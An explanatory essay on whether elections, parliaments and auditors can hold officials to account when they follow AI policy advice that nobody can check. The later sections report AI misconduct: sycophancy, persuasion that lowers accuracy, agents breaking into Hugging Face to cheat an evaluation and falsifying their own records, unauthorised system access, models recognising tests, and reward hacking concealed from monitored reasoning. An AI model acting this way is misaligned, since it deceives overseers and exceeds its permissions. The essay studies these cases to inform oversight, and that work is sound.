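# Accountability when officials cannot evaluate superhuman AI policy advice

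## What does it take to hold a government to account?

Democratic accountability requires people who hold public power to explain how they used it to others who can reward or punish them. Elections are the best-known way of doing this. Between elections, parliaments question ministers, auditors examine spending, courts review decisions and inquiries take evidence after failures. Governments have always relied on experts, who have usually known more than the politicians. AI systems can now give policy advice too, and they may eventually reason about policy better than any official, auditor or opposition economist. An elected leader might then follow advice that nobody in the country can check. Whether elections and parliaments could still hold that leader to account depends on what accountability involves, which a hypothetical tax reform can illustrate.

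Suppose a finance minister wants more revenue without pushing people out of work, and asks an AI adviser how to get it. An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends policies, or predicts their effects, for officials, legislators or voters. This one recommends an income tax with eleven brackets instead of five, and tax credits that shrink at odd-looking income levels. It forecasts 3% more revenue in the second year and no loss of jobs. The ministry's economists run the reform through their own model and get a smaller gain. The adviser explains the difference in 400 pages, which the economists can read but cannot assess. The minister adopts the reform anyway, mostly because of the adviser's track record, meaning its past recommendations and forecasts compared with what happened. Parliament, which has fewer economists than the ministry, passes the bill.

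The verification gap is the difference between what the adviser can work out and what the ministry can check. The minister dealt with it by deference, which means adopting a recommendation because of who gave it, without checking the reasons for it. Deference is ordinary and often sensible, and most people defer to their dentist.

Small-scale versions of such an adviser already exist. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model set tax rates across seven brackets for up to 100 simulated workers, each also played by a language model. They compared its schedules with the US federal rates and with the Saez formula, a standard result in tax economics. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) let AI agents test tax policies in a model of the economy before choosing one. Simulated GDP for 2025 was 8.89% higher than when the agents chose without the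 model, and the gain was 10.29% when the simulation included an epidemic. A real economy is a harder test, and Mi and colleagues found abrupt turning points, such as the one in 2020, difficult to predict.

### Information, debate and judgment

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be, for example, a parliament, a court, an audit office or the voters. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, even if the forum never imposes any, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Publishing information is not enough either. A ministry that puts every document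 online is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular body is entitled to question it.

Account-giving therefore has three stages, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls information, debate and judgment. The forum has to understand much more at some stages than at others.

The information stage requires the least expertise. The minister can tell parliament which system the ministry used, what instructions the system received, what it forecast and, later, how much revenue came in. A member of parliament needs no economics to compare the promised 3% with the figure from the tax office. The 400 pages are harder to use. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, points out that government disclosures are often too long and complicated to be useful until civil society organisations digest them. That can help here only if some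 organisation is able to understand the 400 pages.

Debate is where understanding counts most, and the Saez formula gives an idea of what it involves:

$$T'(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}$$

Here $T'(z)$ is the tax rate on the next unit of income for someone earning $z$, $G$ is the weight society gives to the welfare of people who earn more than $z$, $a$ describes how quickly taxpayers thin out at that income, and $e$ is how strongly taxable income responds to tax rates. For example, if $G = 0.2$ and $a = 2$, the formula gives a rate of about 62% when $e$ is 0.25 and about 44% when $e$ is 0.5. An opposition member who thinks the ministry has underestimated how strongly people respond to taxes can say so, cite a study and work out the tax rate it implies.

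The AI planner that Karten and colleagues built sets tax rates by trial and error. It proposes a schedule, simulated workers adjust to it over a simulated tax year, and the best-scoring schedules so far go into the planner's next prompt. This method may well produce better rates than the formula, which treats $e$ as fixed even though changing tax rates changes $e$. But a minister asked to explain the rate in the fourth bracket could only reply that it scored well. Whether that justifies the rate depends on how closely the simulation resembles the country, which is much harder to debate in committee.

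The minister's explanation can be honest and still be inadequate. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a public servant who ranks job candidates with software. She truthfully explains that she had to rank them, she had little time, and the software looked like the fairest and most accurate option. She does not know that the software is unsuited to that post, or why it ranks people as it does. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that no reasonable listener should find her reasons satisfactory. The finance minister is in much the same position. "It has been right before" is a reason to trust the adviser, but it does not explain why there should be eleven brackets.

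Members still have something to debate, because accountability can cover how a minister reached a decision as well as the decision itself. Without anyone having to follow the reasoning about tax, they can ask what the minister told the adviser to aim for, whether anyone sought a second opinion, and how the ministry chose this system over others.

Judgment involves deciding whether a minister deserves a sanction and then imposing it. Imposing it takes votes but no understanding of tax theory. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, rates sanctions as the most workable part of accountability even for an AI system that holds authority and reasons far better than its overseers, but cautions that such a system might find ways around them. A minister is easier to sanction, being a person with a career. Deciding whether the minister deserves a sanction is harder.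 *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability includes "assigning causality and responsibility". If revenue falls by 2%, parliament needs to know whether the reform or a slump in exports caused it. Voters face the same question in retrospective voting, when they reward or punish a government for its results rather than its promises or reasoning.

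Accountability matters even when a reform works. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company whose chief executive has sounder ethical and economic principles than the government. The company builds those principles into software that a public administration uses without understanding it. The community ends up better off, but nobody elected the chief executive. Bovens lists popular control as one purpose of accountability, alongside preventing concentrations of power and helping governments learn from their own record. The loss of learning is the easiest to overlook. A ministry that does not know why a reform worked will not notice when the conditions it depended on no longer hold.

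### The chain from voters to officials

Political scientists describe parliamentary government as a chain of principals and agents. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it and answers to the principal for it. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) analysed this chain, and a 2003 book of the same title traced it through 17 West European countries.

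Accounts go in the opposite direction. Bovens notes that everyone in the middle has both roles, with the minister acting as a forum for the officials below and an actor before parliament. Only the voters at one end and the civil servants at the other have a single role. So if the officials cannot tell the minister why the tax credits shrink where they do, the minister cannot tell parliament, and members cannot tell their voters.

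Delegation can go wrong at any link in two ways. One is what economists call adverse selection, where the principal picks a bad agent because ability and motives are hard to see in advance. For example, a prime minister might appoint an amateur to the finance ministry. The other is moral hazard, where a capable agent behaves badly once in place because the principal cannot see what it is doing. A highly competent finance minister might hide a tax break for a donor's industry in clause 214 of a bill.

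Strøm suggests that parliamentary government may be particularly suitable for dealing with adverse selection but is less certain to cure moral hazard. This is plausible because ministers in such systems have generally spent years in a party and in parliament, so their colleagues know what they are like, whereas few people can watch what a minister does with a long finance bill. In 2000, though, Strøm already thought the methods for screening candidates were weakening.

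Delegation can succeed even when the principal knows less than the agent. Lupia and McCubbins (2000) argue in *Representation or abdication?* that citizens use institutions to make delegation succeed, contrary to the common view that conflicting interests and a lack of information turn it into abdication. Caputo (2025) observes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that administrative law already governs agencies that are more expert than the legislatures that created them and that may stray from their original goals. A voter does not have to understand the tax credits if an opposition economist does and has a motive to speak up. The hypothetical reform is troubling because there is no such economist.

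The AI adviser has no formal place in the chain of delegation, since parliament has delegated nothing to it and the minister signs the bill. In practice it acts as an agent of whoever consults it, one step below the civil servants, and when officials defer to it, it effectively makes the choice. A member's researcher may also use it to summarise the bill, and a voter may ask it whether the bill is any good. If they all consult the same system as the ministry, parliament's scrutiny of the ministry will partly consist of the system assessing its own advice.

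Adverse selection at this new link means choosing a system that is worse than it looks. Moral hazard takes a less familiar form. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but can exploit loopholes in objectives that their designers specified imperfectly. An adviser instructed to raise second-year revenue might recommend a schedule that pulls tax payments forward from later years. Its forecast would come true, but the treasury would be no richer. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated, or tailored their behaviour to the test. This makes adverse selection worse, because a ministry has to choose its adviser by testing it.

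When a reform fails, a person still has to account for it. Parliaments commonly hold the minister responsible for everything their subordinates do, which Bovens calls hierarchical accountability. This has the great advantage of giving parliament someone to question, but it leaves out others, including the company that trained the system and the officials who wrote its instructions. Loi and Spielkamp argue that answerability exists only in form if the software serves the developer's own priorities but the public can demand an answer only from the administrator, not the developer.

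### Three degrees of uncheckable advice

How serious this problem is depends on the advice. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by how hard it is to verify the outcome. A mathematical proof requires little trust in whoever produced it, while open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. For policy advice, when the outcome can be checked also matters, because parliament votes before the results are known.

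Some advice is slow to check, but a competent reviewer with the data and enough time could follow the reasons and find a mistake. The part of the tax reform that sets out what each type of household will pay is an example, because checking it takes a lot of arithmetic but nothing harder. If three weeks before the vote is too short, parliament can take three months or hire more people, and if a company's trade secrets prevent the check, it can pass a law requiring disclosure. Information, debate and judgment all still work, but they take longer. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, aims to make more advice checkable in this way.

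Other advice can be checked only by its results. Nobody can follow the reasoning, but the adviser has made a prediction that can be compared with what happens, like the 3% rise in revenue. Mi and colleagues report that their one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of the observed levels of output, consumption and productive capital, and a reader can give that some weight without understanding the model. Parliament can do little to debate the adviser's reasons, but it can compare the forecast with the outcome and act on the difference. It has to wait for that outcome, and Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) note in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* that the effects of a policy may appear several quarters after the decision. One good year is also weak evidence, since the ministry's own economists might have done as well by luck.

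Some advice cannot be checked even afterwards. Suppose the adviser also said that this schedule was the best one available, and that growth over twenty years would be higher than under any milder reform. Revenue figures cannot settle that, because nobody can observe the economy in which parliament voted the bill down. Economists see the same problem in credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives the example of a taxi passenger in an unknown city who arrives and still cannot tell whether the driver took the long way round. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) remark in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that paying the bill does not end the customer's worry. A parliament in this position keeps all its formal powers, but it cannot know whether the minister deserves dismissal or applause.

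A single bill can contain advice that ranges from easy to impossible to check, and the difficulty depends partly on who is checking. Most voters cannot check household tax tables that a ministry could work through slowly. The difficulty also depends on preparation. If nobody recorded the revenue forecast before the reform took effect, or if the adviser could quietly revise it along the way, nobody can test it against the results, even though keeping a record would have taken almost no effort.

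## How good is AI policy advice, and how much do leaders use it?

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems now match the best human forecasters and beat them on some. There is much less evidence on how well AI can predict what would happen if a government chose one policy rather than another, which is what ministers usually ask.

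### Forecasting against expert humans

In a spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus set ten professional forecasters against the ten best of 173 AI systems on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems could not copy them, then combined each side's answers into a team forecast. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a lead that could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI team trailing by 4.87 points to leading by 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for the following season.

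| Season | AI team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The best individuals still outperform AI. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and lower is better. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026,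 according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead and projected parity slightly later, in November 2026.

AI has overtaken the superforecasters on the benchmark's questions generated from data series, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Seventeen AI entries ranked above them in July. The other half of the benchmark comes from prediction platforms and includes more one-off events. The top system on that half, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, but the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

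Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much this means for decision-makers. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the prediction-platform questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which is not the sort of problem its clients bring. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually win by chance. The Metaculus tournaments largely answer the complaint about old forecasts, since humans and AIs answered the same questions in the same season, but the complaint about the type of question is harder to answer.

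The questions taken from prediction markets are also a problem, because forecasters receive the current market price with each one. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that 442 did worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it after adjusting for the number of tests. A government considering an unannounced tax reform has no such price to start from.

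Even so, some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now considers AI systems close to the top human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition.

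### Predicting what a policy would do

The finance minister in the tax example wanted a conditional forecast of what would happen to revenue if parliament passed the reform. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) discusses such forecasts with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The staff thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, and would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They expected to have a proper measurement within a few months.

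An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a minister. Governments often raise taxes when revenue is already falling, so a forecast that revenue will be low if a tax reform passes may be accurate even though the reform itself raises revenue. The minister needs to know what difference the reform makes. Alexander describes a possible method, in which an AI system forecasts every combination of circumstances and then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, but nobody has measured how well it works. This is hard to measure because researchers can't observe what would have happened under a different policy. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload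 a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Randomised trials offer a real-world version of this, because the people who did not receive a programme show roughly what would have happened without it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the effects. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple rule that predicts the average effect found in the other papers. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, those errors would be about 0.8 and 1.2 points. The models were also fairly good at judging their own uncertainty,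 in that the effects to which they gave wide ranges were harder to predict.

Of these results, Vivalt's comes closest to policy advice. The studies Vivalt began with include school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food assistance. But an average of other papers' results is a weak benchmark, and beating it does not show that the model would beat an economist who had spent ten years on the subject. Trials also mostly measure a programme's effects on the people who receive it, whereas a national tax reform changes wages, prices and the behaviour of people it was never aimed at.

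Researchers use simulations to test AI advice on a whole economy. Dubey and colleagues caution that a language model's policies can sound reasonable without fitting economic dynamics, so they had a model choose policies inside six simulated economies and scored the consequences. This is a sensible way to catch advice that only sounds reasonable, but it does not show how the model would compare with a finance ministry's staff. Neither do the tax experiments by Karten and colleagues, which compared AI with a formula and with existing US rates.

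None of these tests covers the quality of draft bills or the legal side of policy advice, such as noticing that a tax credit conflicts with an existing statute. The evidence on drafting is mostly about how often politicians use AI.

### What leaders and legislators have disclosed

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. He gave as examples the questions "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" (quoted in Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). He named ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and said that his colleagues also used AI in their daily work.

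The reaction was hostile. PC Gamer put an objection from Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, in its headline: "We didn't vote for ChatGPT". Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role* excerpts the Guardian's report, which included the reply that nobody entered security-sensitive information and that the tools served "more as a ballpark". The interview is good evidence that a head of government consulted chatbots about policy, but not that he deferred to them. Asking for a second opinion implies having a first one, and Kristersson did not name a decision that a chatbot had changed.

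Swedish legislators have been less open about using AI. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built a detector to estimate how much of the legislators' writing comes from AI. They took 1,400 motions (proposals from members of parliament) from before chatbots were available and had a language model summarise each one, then write a new motion from the summary. They trained the detector to tell the original motions from the generated ones, and in tests on single paragraphs it was right 97% of the time. They then ran it on recent motions of at least 2,000 characters.

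The Swedish detector flagged at least one paragraph in 9.4% of motions in the 2025–26 session, up from 1.0% in 2021–22. When applied to whole motions, it flagged 6.5%, up from almost none. The researchers also ran a separate English detector on written statements, which ministers use to make announcements to the UK Parliament. It flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of statements from the first four months of 2026. Some of these will be false alarms, since it also flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Swedish figure for whole motions is more reliable, because that method wrongly flagged only one motion out of thousands in 2021–22.

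Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for mentions of AI tools and found none that disclosed using one. Delaryd (2026), in *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI*, reports no large differences between the Swedish parties. Minerva Suvanto said in a press release that AI text is often so well written and convincing that the politicians submitting it may miss its mistakes. But the study looked only at language, so the detector cannot distinguish a flagged motion whose policy a chatbot suggested from one in which a chatbot tidied up a member's own idea. This distinction matters a lot for accountability, because politicians have always had help with their prose.

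Elsewhere the use of AI in lawmaking has been more open. In Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention a 2023 Brazilian law written entirely by AI and a model the French government built to help parliament deal with amendments. They also report that by the end of 2024, 20% of state-level legislative staff in the United States said they used AI, and another 40% were considering it. Use has probably grown since then.

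### Rules and denials from government departments

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says that AI must not be the final decision-maker on government advice and services. The rule appears in its AI statement, dated 1 May 2026 and archived on the APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* page. On its own, an official could satisfy this rule by approving a recommendation without understanding it. The statement also requires staff to examine AI outputs critically and be able to justify their decisions, a much stronger requirement that the finance ministry in the tax example would probably fail.

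The same statement promises that the department uses interpretable models and that clear explanations are available for decisions made using AI. That promise will be hard to keep with large language models, because their developers cannot yet fully explain how the models produce an answer.

Irish government departments deny using AI to answer questions from the media or from TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reports that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate these answers. The restriction helps protect accountability, since parliamentary questions are one of the main ways to get ministers to explain themselves. There is no particular reason to disbelieve the departments, but their denials don't establish how often civil servants actually use AI to write answers.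 In Sweden, politicians' disclosures would not have shown how common AI text was.

### How people treat advice from a machine

Rules like these assume that the person reviewing the advice will exercise some judgement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) distinguished two ways this can fail when public officials receive algorithmic advice. In automation bias, an official follows the system despite other evidence that it is wrong. In selective adherence, an official follows the advice only when it fits what they already believed. Selective adherence may be worse for a parliament trying to find out why the government acted, because the official has not in effect given the decision away, as in automation bias, but has gained an impressive-looking justification for it. Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the complete opposite is a reasonable precaution against selective adherence, as long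 as he seriously considered some of the answers.

The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Human experts influenced people's judgements more than algorithms did, so people do not automatically defer to a machine. But over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When a system they had come to rely on gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Spatola gives no sample sizes or effect sizes and does not say that the participants were officials, so these findings indicate at most the direction of the effects. If they hold for ministers, a long run of good advice would make a ministry less able to notice the first bad recommendation.

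Asking the system to explain itself may not help much. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, mainly when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to scrutinise the answer. The 400-page explanation in the tax example does not meet the first condition, because the ministry's economists could run their own model several times before they finished reading it.

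## Why is AI policy advice hard to check?

An adviser can be far more capable than the people it advises and still give them answers they can check. The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1939, is an example. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if that measure is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is very quick to verify, although a brute-force search would almost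 certainly have missed it. A sceptic computes one determinant and then checks that two different inputs to the map give the same output, which means that no other map can recover the input from the output.

Computers can check much longer arguments than people can. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of several major results in Lean, a language in which a small program tests every step against the rules of logic. A reader who cannot follow such a proof has to trust the program and confirm that the statement it checked is the one they care about.

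No program can check the finance minister's tax reform this way. Its effects appear only after parliament has voted, and the country adopts it once, in whatever economic conditions prevail. People also disagree about what would count as success, so there is no agreed statement to prove in Lean. If the reform raises 3% more revenue by taxing pensioners more and young couples less, two economists could accept every number in the forecast and still vote differently.

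Software can still check parts of the advice, such as whether the eleven brackets overlap or whether the tax office's code matches the bill. But correct parts do not guarantee good advice. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, discuss police forces that use general-purpose AI to summarise witness statements and analyse intelligence. They point out that such a text can omit or overemphasise relevant evidence, so that "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". They also cite tests in which AI-written programs often passed automatic checks but were still unfit for use, even though success is unusually easy to measure in computer code.

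Relins and Birks argue that open-ended AI output has no settled standard of correctness. That fits a recommendation about who should pay more tax, but it is too strong for a revenue forecast, which will eventually prove right or wrong. They also think that evidence from one setting transfers poorly to another when the standard of success keeps changing. A ministry should therefore be careful about accepting a system's advice on pensions because it has a good record on revenue forecasts.

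### Supervising a more capable system

AI developers have a similar problem during training. A model proposes answers, people or other AI systems grade them, and training makes answers like those graded highly more likely. This works well as long as the graders can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where they can't. Without it, training on those tasks rewards answers that look good to the grader, and the ministry then has the same trouble telling whether an answer is good when it decides whether to accept it.

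A standard result in statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. Let $q$ be how much better than average a recommendation really is, and $r$ how much better it looks to a reviewer. If the reviewer's errors are random, and both quality and errors follow a bell curve, the expected quality of a recommendation that looks $r$ better than average is

$$E[q \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\, r$$

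where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of real quality and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the reviewer's errors. When the two variances are equal, half of a recommendation's apparent advantage is real. If the subject becomes harder to judge and the errors have three times the variance of quality, only a quarter is real. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the errors are random. An adviser trained on reviewers' grades will tend to learn which errors they make and produce answers that benefit from them.

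Most proposals for scalable oversight are meant to make the reviewer's job easier. Developers can split a task into pieces that people can judge, have another AI system look for mistakes, or stage an AI debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a less capable judge. Splitting up the task helps a great deal with the household tax tables but less with misleading emphasis, because a reviewer who approves each piece may never notice what all of them left out.

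### How advice that looks good can be wrong

The least sinister possibility is that an adviser reports its best estimate and is wrong, because the data are thin or the economy has changed since its training. GPT-6 Astra's median error in Vivalt's tests was 0.053 standard deviations. A typical school programme raises test scores by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so errors of this size could easily change which programme a minister picks. Honest errors are relatively easy to discover, since the adviser is not hiding them and a system from another developer may not share them.

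Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, arises because people tend to give higher grades to answers that agree with them, so training on those grades teaches a model to agree. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and had more trust in the systems that gave them. The questions were about personal conflicts, but a minister who mentions a preference for lower top tax rates gives an AI adviser the same kind of cue. A ministry can test for this by having two officials describe the same problem but state opposite preferences, then comparing the recommendations.

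Training can also reward persuasiveness at the expense of truth. A persuasive adviser changes the user's view instead of adapting to it, as a sycophantic one does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. They were trying to make the models persuasive, which a ministry presumably would not do, but a developer could get some of the same effect by accident if it trained an adviser on whether officials accepted its recommendations.

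The developer can also influence advice through the training data, the behaviour it rewards and the standing instructions it gives the model. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time under ordinary conditions. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suggested that the increase was a side effect of training it to follow Chinese political requirements. A ministry would have great difficulty noticing a similar effect in policy advice, because an official can't tell from a single answer that the model would have given a better one on another subject. CrowdStrike found the difference only by sending a large number of requests.

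Finally, training might lead an adviser to pursue aims that nobody asked for. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), they were trying to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that the agents had researched ways to edit or delete the records of their own work. Henry reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications. All were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

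These agents were taking a hacking test, and an adviser that writes about tax brackets has fewer opportunities to do damage, but the underlying tendencies are not specific to hacking. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed partly to poor operational security. It also identified motivated reasoning in the models and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning would be particularly hard to spot in a policy adviser, because producing good arguments for a recommendation is part of its job.

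### Reading a model's written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and having a person or another AI system read it is one of the more useful safeguards available. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had the system been running.

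AI policy advice is hard to check because a model's written reasoning can stop reflecting what the model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the wording would have thought the model's behaviour was improving.

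Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The penalised run was not part of any production model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

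Governments could create the same pressure without meaning to. Suppose a parliament required ministries to publish their AI adviser's written reasoning, and the developer responded by training the model to avoid passages that would embarrass a minister. The published reasoning would become more presentable but might also become less informative. Relins and Birks similarly think that general-purpose AI often gives fluent rationalisations instead of explanations.

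Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning as they improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Vincent Cheng adds that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an unusually strong ability to control the content of its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

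### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly. A model represents information as long lists of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

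Goodfire's narrower method uses probes, small programs that check a model's activations for a particular pattern, to detect reward hacking as it happens. A ministry might one day use such a probe to detect when its AI adviser is optimizing for a good score instead of good policy.

Anthropic's priorities give a fair idea of how far such tools have come. Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team used to concentrate on a complete account of how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,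 Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that they were giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems, and wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length in complex settings.

The translations can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they confirmed their main findings with independent methods. Investigators may also lack access to the model. Henry observes that METR's investigators could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, let alone examine its activations, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not query it either. A finance ministry that rents its AI adviser from a company would normally have no access to the model's internals. It could get access by running an open model on its own computers,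 and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several popular open models.

Even a perfect tool of this kind could show parliament only that the adviser believed its forecast and was not flattering the minister, not that the forecast was right. The adviser's internal workings would look just as sincere if it had made an honest mistake.

### When disclosure stops helping

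Governments usually respond to secrecy about a technology by requiring disclosure. Whether that works depends on what stops the overseer from understanding the system. Rost distinguishes six kinds of opacity, using examples of AI oversight and one comparison with nuclear inspection.

| Kind of opacity | What gets in the overseer's way | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
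| Proprietary | A company keeps an understandable method secret | US criminal sentencing software | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much material to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Technical bodies decide what words such as "fairness" mean in practice | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | There is nothing physical to inspect | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
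| Adversarial | The system recognises a test and changes its behaviour | UK AI Security Institute | No |
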